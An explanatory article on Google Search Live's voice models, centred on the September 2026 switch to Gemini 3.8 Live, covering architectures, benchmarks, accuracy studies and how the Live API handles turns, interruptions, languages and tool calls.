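# Google Search Live's move to Gemini 3.8 Live in September 2026

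## What Search Live is and which voice models it used before September 2026

Search Live is a Google Search feature that lets people search by spoken conversation. A person asks a question aloud on a phone, hears a reply in a synthetic voice and sees links to web pages on the screen. They can ask follow-up questions in the same conversation and turn on the phone's camera to ask about something in view. Google first offered the feature to volunteer testers in the United States in June 2025, and it has been available in more than 200 countries and territories since March 2026.

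Search Live's spoken replies come from Gemini, Google's family of AI models, and Google has changed the model several times. It moved Search Live to Gemini 3.8 Live on 15 September 2026 (Schwartz, *Google Search Live Now Uses Gemini 3.8 Live*, 2026) and began replacing that model with Gemini 4 Live on 2 December (Schwartz, *Google Search Live Now Uses Gemini 4*, 2026).

Google has published little about Search Live's internal design. The company names the models and lists improvements in its announcements, but most of the technical detail concerns the Gemini Live API, which outside developers use to access Google's real-time voice models. The version in Search Live may differ from the one developers get, so a figure for one may not apply to the other.

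### Using Search Live

Users start a conversation by opening the Google app on an Android phone or an iPhone and tapping the Live icon under the search bar. At the US launch in September 2025, the news site 9to5Google described a waveform that fills the screen and changes shape depending on whether the user or Google is speaking. Buttons below it mute the microphone, turn on the camera and open a written transcript.

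The person then talks. When Liza Ma, a product director at Google Search, announced the first version, she gave the example of someone packing a suitcase who asks how to keep a linen dress from wrinkling, hears some tips, and then asks what to do if it wrinkles anyway. Links appear on the screen while the voice is speaking. *Search Live* (Ma, 2025) attributes the range of those links to "query fan-out", in which Google splits one question into several related searches and draws on the results of all of them.

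With the camera, people can also ask about things that are hard to describe in words. Google's *5 ways to get real-time help by going Live with Search* gives the example of someone setting up a home theater, who points the phone at the equipment and asks which cable goes where without looking up the television's make and model. In another example, someone shows the camera a pile of board games and asks which would suit the group. People already using Google Lens, the company's visual search tool, can tap Live there to start a conversation with the camera on.

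Google's help page *Have a real-time conversation with Live in Search* describes the feature as it stood before its worldwide expansion in March 2026. Users had to be 18 or over. They could interrupt a reply by tapping a button marked Wave, then add a detail or change the subject. The conversation could continue while they used another app or locked the phone, but the camera switched off and did not come back on by itself. Tapping the transcript button ended the spoken conversation and opened it as text, which the user could keep, continue by typing or delete.

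### How it differs from AI Mode and Gemini Live

That transcript opens in AI Mode, the part of Google Search that answers with AI-written text and links. Google introduced AI Mode as a US experiment in early 2025 and began offering it more widely at its developer conference that May, according to its post *Introducing AI Mode in India*. Users normally type a question and read the answer, but they can also include an image. In the summer of 2025, Google announced in *New ways to learn and explore with AI Mode in Search* that it was adding support for PDF files and a side panel for longer projects such as study plans.

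Search Live runs inside AI Mode and shares its history. Someone who has typed a few questions can tap Live and continue by voice. Skimming, comparing sources and going back are harder with a spoken answer than a written one, because the listener hears it in order and at the speaker's pace. The links and the transcript partly make up for this.

Gemini Live is easier to confuse with Search Live because the names are alike and Google has used the same voice models in both. Gemini Live is part of the Gemini app, Google's general-purpose assistant. According to Google's *Talk naturally with Gemini Live*, users can share their phone's whole screen or camera view with it. They can also ask it to work with other services, including Google Calendar, Google Keep, Google Home and Spotify, for example to add an event to a calendar. Google's help page for Search Live lists no such actions. Search Live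 is meant to answer questions and lead people to web pages.

The two products also handle interruptions differently. Gemini Live users can interrupt by speaking, and can turn that setting off, while Search Live users tap the Wave button, according to its help page. A claim about one product may therefore not be true of the other, even when a single announcement covers both.

Google has been trying to make Search Live easier to find. In August 2026 it was testing a single toolbar that let people swipe between ordinary voice search, AI Mode, Search Live and the tool for identifying songs, as Mehrotra reported in *Google's voice search redesign could make its AI search tools easier* (2026). In ordinary voice search, by far the oldest of these features, the phone converts a spoken query into text and runs it as a normal search.

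### Cascaded systems and native audio models

There are two main ways to build a system that answers speech with speech, and Search Live's December 2025 upgrade concerned the choice between them.

A cascaded system chains three models together. When someone asks aloud how long to boil an egg, a speech recognizer transcribes the question, a language model (the kind of AI behind text chatbots) writes an answer, and a speech synthesizer turns the answer into speech. *Discourse-Aware Dual-Track Streaming Response for Low-Latency Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2026) describes this as the design of most practical spoken dialogue systems. It lets a team replace the recognizer or the synthesizer without rebuilding the rest.

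The drawback is delay. Each model depends on the output of the one before it, so the waiting times add up. *X-Talk* (2025), a paper that defends modular systems of this kind, divides the delay into three parts:

time to first audio ≈ time to finish the transcript + time to write the first sentence + time to voice the first sentence

Time to first audio is the time between the end of the user's question and the first sound of the reply. Only the reply's first sentence counts toward this delay, because the synthesizer can start on it while the language model is still writing the rest. A long opening sentence therefore makes the whole system feel slow. In the *X-Talk* measurements, the language model and the synthesizer accounted for most of the delay. The recognizer added less because it can do much of its work while the person is still talking. People in conversation usually take their turn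 in less than a second, so a cascade that takes longer leaves a noticeable gap.

A cascade also loses information at its first step, because the transcript keeps the words but not how the person said them. "Great, another delay" reads the same whether the speaker is pleased or annoyed. Errors also carry over to later steps. If the recognizer mishears a name, the language model has no recording to check it against. *ChipChat* (2025) lists both problems, but also notes that several studies found well-made cascades more accurate than single speech models at understanding spoken language.

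A native audio model, also called a speech-to-speech model, takes in sound and produces sound using a single network, without writing a transcript in between. The phone sends audio in short slices, which the model processes as they arrive. Saboo and Akil (2025), in *A developer's guide to Gemini Live API in Vertex AI*, present this kind of model as Google's replacement for the three-model chain. They say the single model has much lower delay and can pick up tone, emotion and pace from the raw audio. An app can still show a written record, because the Gemini Live API can transcribe both sides of the conversation separately.

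Google has also offered developers a design between the two, called "half-cascade" in *How to Use Audio, Image and Video*, a guide to Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK), a set of tools for building AI agents. A half-cascade model takes in sound directly, like a native audio model, but writes its answer as text and passes it to a speech synthesizer. This preserves the speaker's tone in the input but makes the spoken reply somewhat less natural. The guide recommends native audio for natural conversation and half-cascade for reliable use of outside tools, such as a search function. It also lists slower initial responses as a drawback of native audio, which it attributes to such models being unable to return plain text. This is in tension with Saboo and Akil's speed claims and suggests that architecture alone does not determine how quickly a product replies.

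Whether a model that receives sound actually makes use of it is a separate matter, and an independent researcher, Jayadev Billa, tested it. Billa (2026), in *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, starts from a definition of what a transcript leaves out. Let A be the audio, T its transcript and Y the correct answer to some task. The "acoustic surplus" of the task is

ΔI = I(A; Y) − I(T; Y)

I(A; Y) is the mutual information between the audio and the answer, which measures how much knowing the audio reduces uncertainty about the answer. I(T; Y) is the same quantity for the transcript. The surplus is close to zero for a factual question, because the words contain everything needed, but it can be large for detecting sarcasm. Billa hypothesizes that where the surplus is near zero, a speech model and a cascade built around the same language model should give the same answers and make the same mistakes.

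He compared four speech models with cascades that used Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognizer. For the three open models, he built each cascade around the same language model or a close match, so that differences in reasoning would not distort the comparison. One of them, Ultravox, behaved almost exactly like its cascade. When both put a news story in the wrong category, they chose the same wrong category 96% of the time. In one question, "mountie" came out as "Amante", which removed the clue pointing to Canada, and both systems answered New York instead of Toronto. Other models differed more from their cascades but did not necessarily do better.

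The comparison included Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, which took in audio and returned text. It scored 68.1% on sarcasm in television clips, while the stronger of the general-purpose cascades scored 60.0%, so the sound apparently helped. On recognizing emotions, Gemini scored 51.9% and the cascade 51.8%. Background noise hurt Gemini more. When a babble of other voices was as loud as the speaker, its accuracy at judging whether a sentence was positive or negative fell by 10.2 percentage points, while the cascade's fell by 2.6.

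Gemini 2.0 Flash is older than any model Google has named for Search Live, and it did not produce speech in this test, so the scores are weak evidence about later versions. The definition is more useful here. For most questions people ask a search engine, the words are enough, so native audio would probably improve the speed and sound of Search Live's replies more than their factual accuracy, except when a cascade would have misheard the question.

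### From a Labs test to a US launch

Google launched Search Live on 18 June 2025, with voice only, for people in the United States who had joined the AI Mode experiment in Labs, Google's program for testing unfinished features. This version already had most of its current features: spoken answers, links on the screen, a transcript, and conversations that continued in the background.

Ma described the model only as "a custom version of Gemini with advanced voice capabilities", built on Search's own quality and information systems. She did not say whether it was a cascade. Google later said that native audio reached Search Live "for the first time" in December 2025, which implies that the earlier version produced its speech in some other way. It could have been a full cascade or a half-cascade, a design Google was offering to developers in the same period. Google has published nothing that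 shows which it was.

Search Live gained a camera feature about six weeks after its launch. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Live With Video Rolling Out* (2025), dated 30 July, reported that the full version was reaching the same group of US testers that week, after a demonstration at Google's developer conference in May. Google said the feature drew on Project Astra, its research project on assistants that respond to what a camera shows, and that the live feed would let Search take account of different angles and moving objects. The guide for outside developers, however, recommends sending at most one still image a second and warns that this is too slow for following fast movement. Google has not said how many images a second Search Live uses.

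On 24 September 2025, Google stopped requiring users to join Labs, so anyone in the United States could use Search Live in English, by voice or with the camera. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Live No Longer Requires Labs Opt-In Within US* (2025) covered the change the next day. The announcement described access and possible uses but did not mention a new model.

Search Live expanded to India in October, in English and Hindi. Google's *Supercharging Search for India* says the company chose India next because it had more users of voice search and of visual search than any other country. Search Live was available only in these two countries until the following March.

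### Gemini 2.5 Flash Native Audio, December 2025

The first model change Google described by name came on 12 December 2025, when it released an updated Gemini 2.5 Flash Native Audio. Google product director Bibo Xu and research scientist Tara Sainath wrote in *Improved Gemini audio models for powerful voice interactions* that the model had begun rolling out to Gemini Live and Search Live, and that this was the first time Search Live had used native audio.

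They claimed three improvements over the previous version of the model:

- It was better at deciding when to fetch current information during a conversation, and at working the result into its spoken reply without breaking the flow.
- It followed developers' instructions 90% of the time, up from 84%. Put the other way, the share of lapses fell from 16% to 10%. Xu and Sainath did not describe the test behind these figures.
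- It made better use of what the user had said earlier, so that longer conversations held together.

All three comparisons are with an earlier native audio model, which Search Live had not used. They show progress in Google's voice models but are less useful for judging what changed for existing Search Live users, for whom the main difference was probably the voice.

Google's notice to Search Live users, *You can now have more fluid and expressive conversations*, focused on the voice. Google promised more natural-sounding replies and said that Search could now speak at a particular speed. It suggested this for do-it-yourself jobs, where someone with full hands may want slower instructions, and for learning about an unfamiliar subject. The notice contained no measurements of delay or accuracy.

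The update was to reach all US users over the following week. The notice did not mention India, where Search Live had been running for about two months, so it is unclear when users there received the new model.

### Gemini 3.1 Flash Live and the worldwide expansion, March 2026

On 26 March 2026 Google released Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, again for both Search Live and Gemini Live. The model was based on Gemini 3 Pro, according to *Gemini 3.1 Flash Live* (2026), a summary document Google DeepMind published with the release, while the December model belonged to the older 2.5 family. The new model could take in sound, images, video and text, and return sound and text.

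In *Gemini 3.1 Flash Live*, Wu and Ding (2026) announced lower delay and greater precision. They also said that the model was better than its predecessor at recognizing pitch and pace, which a transcript discards, and at adjusting its reply when a user sounded frustrated or confused. For Search Live, they promised only "more helpful and natural responses". Google's claim that the model could follow a conversation for twice as long applied only to Gemini Live.

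*Build real-time conversational agents with Gemini 3.1 Flash Live* (Fortin and Schaeff, 2026), a companion post for developers, said the model completed more tasks in noisy places because it was better at separating relevant speech from sounds such as traffic or a television. The post gave no figures for the improvement. Handling noise matters because people use Search Live on the street or in a kitchen, and Billa had found noise to be the weak point of Gemini 2.0 Flash.

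All speech from the new model also carried SynthID, Google's inaudible watermark, which lets detection software identify a recording as AI-generated.

In the same week, Google opened Search Live in every language and location where AI Mode was available, covering more than 200 countries and territories. In India, where Search Live had worked in English and Hindi, it gained more Indian languages, as IANS's *Google expands Search Live globally, now available in additional Indian languages* (2026) reported. Google said in *Search Live is expanding globally* that its new model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, was "inherently multilingual" and had enabled the expansion.

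The likely reason is that a cascade needs a speech recognizer for each language, a language model that can answer in it and a synthetic voice that can speak it. A weakness in any of these holds up a launch. A multilingual native audio model handles all three tasks and can detect the person's language from the conversation, so they don't have to change a setting. One model can then serve many countries, although Google still has to check its quality in each language.

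The published language counts partly support this explanation. Google Cloud's *Gemini 2.5 Flash with Gemini Live API* lists 24 languages for the earlier native audio model, while Fortin and Schaeff gave more than 90 for Gemini 3.1 Flash Live. With 24 languages, Search Live would not have been available in a local language in many of the countries where AI Mode already worked.

But language coverage cannot have been the only limit. From December to March, Search Live ran in at most two languages, even though its model could speak many more. Google could have opened it in several other countries that winter but did not. It may have been waiting for better quality, enough computing capacity or the next model, but it has not said which. "Enabled" in Google's announcement probably means that the largest obstacle was removed.

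### What Google measured: ComplexFuncBench Audio

Most of Google's claims about these models concern qualities such as naturalness, for which it published no numbers. For both upgrades, however, it did publish scores on ComplexFuncBench Audio, a test of function calling.

Function calling lets an AI model use outside tools. The model produces a short structured request, such as the name of a search tool and the words to search for. Ordinary software carries out the request and returns the result, which the model uses in its answer. A voice model can use function calling to look up a train time during a conversation, but one that does it poorly may request the wrong thing, leave out a detail, or answer from memory when it should have checked.

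ComplexFuncBench is harder because its requests are linked. Google DeepMind describes it as a test of interdependent function calls for travel booking. To find a hotel near an airport, for example, a model might have to look up the airport's location, use that location to search for hotels, and then use one hotel's reference number to check for free rooms. A mistake in the first step makes the later steps wrong too. The original test was in writing, so Google turned each prompt into synthetic speech, played it to the models through the Gemini Live API, and scored the results with the test's published method.

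| Model | Use in Search Live | Score | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Native Audio, September 2025 version | None, by Google's account | 66.0% | 34.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Native Audio, December 2025 version | From December 2025 | 71.5% | 28.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | From March 2026 | 90.8% | 9.2% |

The September 2025 model serves only as a baseline, because native audio did not reach Search Live until December. Google Cloud's *Gemini Live API overview* lists the September model as a public preview for developers. The December version improved on it by 5.5 percentage points. Gemini 3.1 Flash Live then improved on the December version by 19.3 points, cutting the error rate by about two-thirds.

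That is a substantial gain, and it is relevant to Search Live, whose answers depend on information from the web. But it should not be read as a measure of Search Live itself. Google ran the test on its own models and used synthetic speech, which is probably clearer than a real person talking on a busy street. Booking travel through a chain of linked requests also differs from answering a question with a web search, and Google has not explained how Search Live's voice model and search system work together.

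All three scores come from models set to a high thinking level, meaning that they did a good deal of reasoning before they replied. More thinking generally improves accuracy but lengthens the wait. On a separate test of spoken reasoning, Gemini 3.1 Flash Live scored 95.9% at the high level and 70.5% at the minimal one. A product that has to reply almost at once may well use a lower level. Google has not disclosed which level Search Live used, so 90.8% is better understood as what the model could do with time to think.

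### March to September 2026

Google does not appear to have announced any other voice model for Search Live between 26 March and 15 September 2026. When Schwartz reported the September switch, he reviewed the feature's history from the audio-only version to the worldwide release in March, and mentioned no model change between then and September. The toolbar Google was testing in August affected how people open Search Live, not which model produces its voice.

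This is weaker evidence than a statement from Google. The company can change a model without announcing it, and it may have made smaller updates to Gemini 3.1 Flash Live during those months. As far as the public record shows, Search Live used that model until Gemini 3.8 Live replaced it.

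## What changed for Search Live users on 15 September 2026

Google released two voice models on 15 September 2026, Gemini 3.8 Live and the stronger Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking. Ouyang and Jaganathan (2026), in *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Live and 3.8 Live Extended Thinking*, called them Google's "most advanced live dialogue models yet". Search Live received Gemini 3.8 Live. According to Schwartz, Google said that all Search Live users already had the new model that day, whereas the company had planned to roll out the December 2025 upgrade over a week.

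Rajan Patel, Google's vice president of engineering for Search, announced the change on X. He listed three benefits: more helpful responses with web links, the ability to switch languages mid-conversation, and more natural, free-flowing interactions. He gave no measurements. Google had promised very similar things to the first and third for earlier models, so the language switching is the easiest to identify as new.

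### More helpful responses with web links

Search Live had shown links on the screen during its spoken replies since its first test in June 2025. Patel promised better responses, but he did not claim that users would see more links or that Google would choose them differently.

Patel did not say whether the more helpful responses were more accurate, short enough to follow by ear, or better at addressing what the person meant without a second question. Google DeepMind had also promised more helpful responses in March. Neither gave a figure for Search Live, so users could not tell how large either improvement was.

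### Switching languages in mid-conversation

Search Live already supported conversations in many languages before September. In March, Google said people could speak with Search in their "preferred language", which suggests one language per conversation. In the September post, Patel promised that people could change language partway through.

This is useful to anyone who speaks more than one language at home or at work. A person in Mumbai might ask in Hindi how to cook a dish, then ask in English about an ingredient with an English label. If the switch works, they don't have to start a new conversation or repeat the earlier question.

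The older model may also have handled some switches between languages, since it could detect which language a person was speaking without a change of settings. However, Google had not advertised this for Search Live, and it may not have worked reliably.

Patel also did not say whether Search Live can handle two languages mixed within a single sentence, as many bilingual people speak, and he named no languages or pairs of languages. Mixing within a sentence is harder to handle than one question in Hindi and the next in English, because the model has less information for identifying the language and choosing which one to answer in.

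### More natural, free-flowing interactions

Google had made this promise at both previous model changes. Android Authority's *Search Live with Gemini's latest model tries to keep up* described the March model as "purportedly quicker and more natural".

Users would most notice a change in how they interrupt a reply. Patel did not mention interruptions, so it is unclear whether people still had to tap the Wave button or could start speaking.

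Search Live may have improved in some of the same ways as Gemini Live, which had a similar upgrade earlier. In late August, three weeks before the Search Live switch, Google moved Gemini Live from the March model to Gemini 3.5 Live. TechRadar's *Gemini Live just got a major upgrade* reported that the new model was better at handling mid-sentence interruptions, processing live images and blending languages. It could also use other software in the background during a conversation.

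Google does not appear to have announced Gemini 3.5 Live for Search Live. If Search Live did skip that model, its users went straight from the March model to Gemini 3.8 Live and probably gained some of what Gemini Live users had received in August. The September change would then be larger for Search Live than for Gemini Live. This is an inference, because a newer model does not necessarily keep every strength of the one before it, and the app also affects what people can do. For example, users can't interrupt a reply by speaking if the app ignores the microphone while the reply is playing, even if the model handles interruptions well.

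### Which products received which model

Google did not give its stronger new model to Search Live:

| Product | Model from 15 September 2026 | Who received it |
|---|---|---|
| Search Live | Gemini 3.8 Live | Everyone |
| Gemini Live | Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking | Everyone |
| Docs, Gmail and Keep | Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking | Paying subscribers |

Much of the attention went to the products in the lower rows. Li (2026), for example, titled his 9to5Google report *Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking powers Gemini Live, Gmail, & Keep*.

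In December and March, Google had announced the same new model for Search Live and Gemini Live. By September the two products used different models, so a reviewer who tried Gemini Live that autumn was not testing the model in Search Live. Someone with both on the same phone could get different answers to the same question for this reason alone.

Cost and speed are more likely reasons for the split than payment, since Gemini Live users received Extended Thinking free of charge. Gemini 3.8 Live is the cheaper model, which suits a service that answers a very large number of short questions. More reasoning also tends to lengthen the wait for a reply, and many spoken searches, such as for a shop's closing time, need little reasoning once Search has found the right page. Gemini Live and the office products handle more requests with several steps, such as finding an old email and drafting a reply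 to it. Google has not confirmed either reason.

Google announced no menu for choosing a model in Search Live. Users who disliked the new voice model had no announced way to return to the old one, and subscribers had no announced way to get Extended Thinking there. By contrast, paying subscribers worldwide who typed in AI Mode could select the newly released Gemini 3.8 Flash from a menu from 2 September, as Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Using Gemini 3.8 Flash In AI Mode* (2026) reported. Gemini 3.7 Flash had reached AI Mode only a couple of weeks earlier.

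### What Google left unstated

Google published no time to first audio for Search Live before or after the switch. Users also wait for the phone's connection and, when the answer needs current information, for the web search, so a figure for the model alone would not show their full wait.

Google made one comparison later, when it introduced Gemini 4 Live on 2 December. Schwartz reported Google's claim that the newer model cut time to first audio "by over 3x compared to Gemini 3.8 Live". Without a starting time, that ratio gives little indication of how long people waited in the autumn. The wait could have fallen from three seconds to under one, which would transform a conversation, or from 0.6 seconds to under 0.2, which many people would barely notice.

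The company also gave no accuracy figure for Search Live's answers and no number of users. It said the feature is available in more than 200 countries and territories, but not how much people use it. It is therefore hard to say how many people the September switch affected, or whether they talked to Search Live more often afterwards.

### What users and reviewers reported

Gemini 3.8 Live was Search Live's newest model for eleven weeks, from 15 September to 2 December. No review published in that period appears to compare Search Live before and after the switch, and there are no widely reported complaints about the new model's performance in Search Live.

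The closest thing to a verdict is a passing remark in *Google app's Search Live is gearing up for a design overhaul* (Rao, 2026), written three weeks after the switch, that Search Live "does its job pretty well". The Android Authority article is about the screen layout and does not discuss the voice model or describe any test of it, so the remark is weak evidence that the feature was working normally in early October.

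Rao did complain that the camera view filled the whole screen and made some controls hard to spot. In a test version of the Google app, he found an unfinished redesign that shrank the camera view to a small window. Users could move the window between the corners of the screen or minimize it further, leaving more room for the answer. The redesign also removed the glow around the edges of the screen and added a livelier animation when Search Live is listening or responding.

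The new layout had no Transcript button, although Rao could still find transcripts in the AI Mode history. He could not tell whether Google had dropped the button or planned to move it. Transcripts help people check answers by letting them reread what they heard only once. Rao had switched on the redesign from code inside the app, so it shows what Google was working on rather than what users had in October. Google sometimes abandons features at that stage.

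Other coverage concerned Gemini Live. *Gemini Live vs. ChatGPT Voice* (Wankhede, 2026), published by the news site Engadget on 27 September, compared it with OpenAI's voice feature. By then Google had given Gemini Live the Extended Thinking model, so a judgment about how naturally it talks cannot substitute for a review of Search Live.

The lack of reviews has a few likely causes. Google changed the model for everyone at once and announced no way to choose the old one, so a fair comparison would have needed recordings made before 15 September. Reviewers also tend to compare assistants such as Gemini Live and ChatGPT, while Search Live is one feature inside a search app. Satisfied users rarely write about a change they did not notice, and those who were dissatisfied may not have known that the model had changed. The lack of reviews is therefore poor evidence either that the upgrade worked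 well or that it made little difference.

### Evidence on accuracy and link use

Patel promised helpful responses with links. Neither Google nor any outside group appears to have published figures for how often Search Live's answers are right or how often people open the links. Two large 2025 studies of written AI answers show what can go wrong, though both are older than Gemini 3.8 Live and neither tested speech.

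*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) is a study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters. Working in 14 languages, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity questions about the news. They then judged more than 3,000 answers on accuracy, sourcing, context and the separation of fact from opinion.

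They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing was the most common weakness, with serious faults in 31% of answers, such as a missing source or one that did not support the statement attached to it. Major inaccuracies, including invented details and outdated information, appeared in 20%. Gemini did worst of the four, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, mostly because of its sourcing.

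These percentages should not be applied to Search Live, because the journalists tested the Gemini assistant, a different product, and Google has replaced its models several times since. Questions about news are also harder than questions about, for example, removing a wine stain, because facts change quickly and sources disagree. The journalists who did the judging work for organizations whose reporting the assistants use, so they have both expertise and a stake in the result.

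The finding about sources is still relevant to Patel's promise because it shows that an answer can come with links that do not support it. Such errors are probably harder to catch in speech than in text. A Search Live user has to remember what the voice said, work out which link it came from and read the page, perhaps while the voice is still talking, whereas a reader can open the link beside a doubtful sentence and compare the two.

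In *Google users are less likely to click on links when an AI summary appears in the results*, Chapekis and Lieb (2025) of the Pew Research Center studied link use in the browsing records of 900 US adults who had agreed to share them. The records for March 2025 contained 68,879 Google searches, and about 18% produced an AI summary, a short written answer above the ordinary results.

| What people did on the results page | With an AI summary | Without one |
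|---|---|---|
| Clicked an ordinary search result | 8% of visits | 15% of visits |
| Clicked a link inside the summary | 1% of visits | Not applicable |
| Ended their browsing session | 26% of visits | 16% of visits |

The 1% figure is the closest comparison to Search Live, because it measures clicks on links that accompany an AI-written answer, as Search Live's links accompany a spoken one. The gap between 8% and 15% is harder to interpret, because people may click less anyway on the kinds of search where Google shows summaries more often. In the Pew data, a summary appeared for 53% of searches of ten words or more but only 8% of searches of one or two words. Google disputed the study, saying that the method was flawed and the searches studied did not represent Search traffic as a whole.

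Spoken questions tend to be full sentences, like the long searches that most often produced a summary. This makes the study somewhat more relevant to Search Live, even though it focused on typed searches, but the share of people who open a link could still be higher or lower there. It could be lower because people often choose voice when their hands are busy, and Search Live's audio continues when the phone is locked, with no links in view. It could be higher because someone choosing a restaurant or a television may want to open a page before spending money, and can return to the saved conversation later.

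## How Gemini 3.8 Live holds a conversation

Gemini 3.8 Live takes in and produces speech directly. To hold a conversation, it also needs software around it that sends it sound and pictures, detects when the person has finished talking, and stops the reply when they interrupt. Google's *Live API capabilities guide* for outside developers is the fullest public description of how this works.

Google's documentation for Gemini 3.8 Live describes abilities that would let someone point a phone at a dripping kitchen faucet, ask in English why it drips, interrupt the reply to add a detail, and carry on in Spanish while a web search is running. Search Live may not use all of these abilities, or may use them differently.

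### Sound and pictures going in

At the start of a conversation, the app opens a connection to Google's servers and keeps it open. Google Cloud describes it as a stateful WebSocket connection, meaning a two-way link on which the server keeps track of what has already been sent. The phone sends sound in small pieces while the person is still speaking. The standard input is 16,000 samples a second at 16 bits each, or 32 kilobytes a second, and the reply is 24,000 samples a second. Because the link is two-way, the phone can keep sending sound while a reply is playing.

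The camera sends still images over the same connection, at most one a second. These are enough to show the type of faucet and where water is collecting, but they would miss most of the drops, which take only about a fifth of a second to fall into the sink. The camera is therefore more useful for a question such as "which part is this?" than for "is it dripping faster now?"

The model converts the sound, images and text it receives into small units called tokens. Its context window is the number of tokens it can take into account at once. Google's *Manage sessions for the Live API*, which predates the release of Gemini 3.8 Live, lists 25 tokens for a second of sound, 258 for a second of video, and a context window of 128,000 tokens for every model in the Live API.

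By default, Google limits a session to 15 minutes with sound alone and two minutes with the camera on. It attributes these limits to the context window, but the user's input fills only part of it:

15 minutes of sound: 900 × 25 = 22,500 tokens

2 minutes of sound and video: 120 × (25 + 258) = 33,960 tokens

At those rates, sound alone would fill the window in about 85 minutes, and sound with video in about seven and a half. The model's replies and any text also take up space, though probably not enough to explain the difference. Google may have left a wide margin. It warns that if the history outgrows the window, the model may invent things or slow down, or the session may end.

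Fixing a faucet can take longer than two minutes. Google's *Session management with Live API*, also written before the September release, explains that developers can extend a session by turning on compression, which keeps a sliding window of the conversation so that it can continue without a time limit. Each connection lasts about 10 minutes, but the server warns the app before closing it. The app can resume the same session on a new connection within two hours.

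Search Live presumably uses similar compression, since its conversations can continue in the background while people do other things. By the end of a long repair, compression may have removed the first pictures of the faucet from the context window, and the person might have to show it again.

### Detecting the end of a question

Speech has no equivalent of pressing Enter, so the server uses silence to detect when the user has finished speaking. Google calls this voice activity detection. By default, the server ends the user's turn after about 800 milliseconds without speech.

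Google recommends a compromise of 500 to 800 milliseconds for that pause. Someone looking under a sink might say "Why does this keep dripping from the..." and stop to find the word "spout". If the server waited only 100 or 200 milliseconds, it would treat the question as two fragments, and the model would lose the connection between them. If it waited two seconds or more, every reply would feel slow.

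This pause is part of the time to first audio:

time to first audio ≈ silence before the turn ends + network delay + time for the model to produce its first sound

If the network and the model together took half a second, the user would wait about 1.3 seconds at the default setting. A faster model could shorten only that half second. People usually reply in less than a second in conversation, so the default pause takes up most of the time in which a reply would feel natural.

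The phone can save time by detecting the end of speech itself. It then signals the server, which responds at once instead of waiting through the silence. If the phone misses the end, the server's own detector takes over. Google calls this hybrid detection and added it to the guide in August 2026, according to Tech Dev Notes' *Gemini Docs*, a log of changes to Google's documentation. Google could use this method in Search Live because it makes both the app and the servers, but it has not said whether it does.

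A smaller problem is that the first syllable may be over by the time the detector recognizes a voice. The server therefore includes a short stretch of sound from just before that moment, so that the first word isn't cut off.

If the user turns away to ask someone else in the kitchen for a wrench, a detector that only checks for speech would treat the request as a question for the phone. Developers can turn on proactive audio, which lets the model stay silent when the input is irrelevant to the conversation.

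### Handling an interruption

The model begins its reply by explaining that a worn washer often makes a spout drip. At the same time, it requests a web search for repair instructions. The person interrupts to say that the water is coming from the handle.

In the Live API, the detector keeps running during the reply, so the user can interrupt by speaking. The server then cancels and discards the rest of the reply. It also notifies the app, which has to stop the sound and clear any audio waiting to play. Otherwise, the old reply would keep playing over the user's voice.

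The server keeps in the conversation's history only what it had already sent to the phone, which may be more than the phone had time to play. If the unplayed part included a warning to shut off the water first, the history would contain a warning the user never heard, and the model might not repeat it. Google does not discuss this case, but it follows from keeping what the server sent rather than what the phone played.

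After an interruption, the server also cancels any pending function calls and sends the app a list of them. In the faucet example this does little harm, because a search about leaking spouts is no longer useful. It would be more of a nuisance if the person had only said "okay" while the model was speaking and the detector had mistaken that for an interruption.

The Live API can also support interruption by a button such as Search Live's Wave. A developer can turn off automatic detection and have the app mark the start and end of each turn, and a button could supply those signals. Pressing a button is less convenient than speaking, but it prevents coughs and background voices from interrupting a reply.

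### Following a change of language

After explaining about the handle, the person asks in Spanish whether they need to shut off the water. The model can detect the new language and answer in it. The earlier English conversation and the pictures are still available in the same session, so the person doesn't have to explain which faucet they mean.

In *Google's new speech model Gemini 3.8 Live supports real-time reasoning*, a report for the technology news site SiliconANGLE, Wheatley (2026) put the number of languages at 97 and said that both new models could switch between them during a conversation. Google's guide lists 99, but it has separate entries for simplified and traditional Chinese and for Brazilian and European Portuguese. Counting Chinese and Portuguese once each gives 97, which probably explains the difference.

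Native audio models select the language automatically, and developers cannot set it with a language code. They therefore lack a simple way to correct the model when it gets the language wrong. Very short remarks are the most likely to cause this error. For example, "no" is the same word in English and Spanish, so only the accent and the rest of the conversation could show which language to use next.

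Google promised language switching to developers before it promised it to Search Live users. By March 2026, Google Cloud was advertising "seamless multilingual switching" for Gemini 2.5 Flash Native Audio, the model family Search Live had adopted in December 2025. The ability therefore probably predates Gemini 3.8 Live, though the newer model may have switched more reliably or among more languages.

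In *Build real-time voice applications with Gemini 3.8 Live and 3.5 Transcribe*, a Google post for developers, thorwebdev (2026) promised "accent consistency" and support for more than 97 languages but gave no measurements. Accent consistency would presumably mean that listeners hear a steady accent within each language instead of one that drifts from sentence to sentence.

### Searching while the conversation continues

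To get up-to-date instructions for a faucet that leaks at the handle, the model requests a new search. If the request is a blocking function call, the model stops until the result arrives. Google Cloud's *Asynchronous function calling with Gemini Live API* describes how the sound then stops and the user waits in silence. If the call is non-blocking, the conversation continues while other software runs the search, which is called background tool calling.

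Gemini 3.8 Live replaced Gemini 3.1 Flash Live in Search Live. In the Live API, the older model supported only blocking tool calls, so it could not begin its response until it had the result. Gemini 3.8 Live uses non-blocking calls by default, though developers can still choose blocking ones. Google had offered non-blocking calls before March. Its *Tool use with Live API* lists them for a 2.5-generation model, so the September release restored a feature that the 3.1 model lacked.

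In the faucet example, the Spanish question about the water needs no search, so the model can answer it while the search for instructions is still running. When the result arrives, the developer's settings determine what happens:

- The model breaks off and reports the result immediately.
- It finishes what it is saying first, then reports the result.
- It says nothing and keeps the result for later in the conversation.

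Finishing first would suit the faucet example best, because the user should hear the whole answer about the water before the repair instructions. Interrupting makes more sense for urgent news, such as a gate change for someone heading to a flight. Google Cloud recommends non-blocking calls for lookups that only read information, including web searches.

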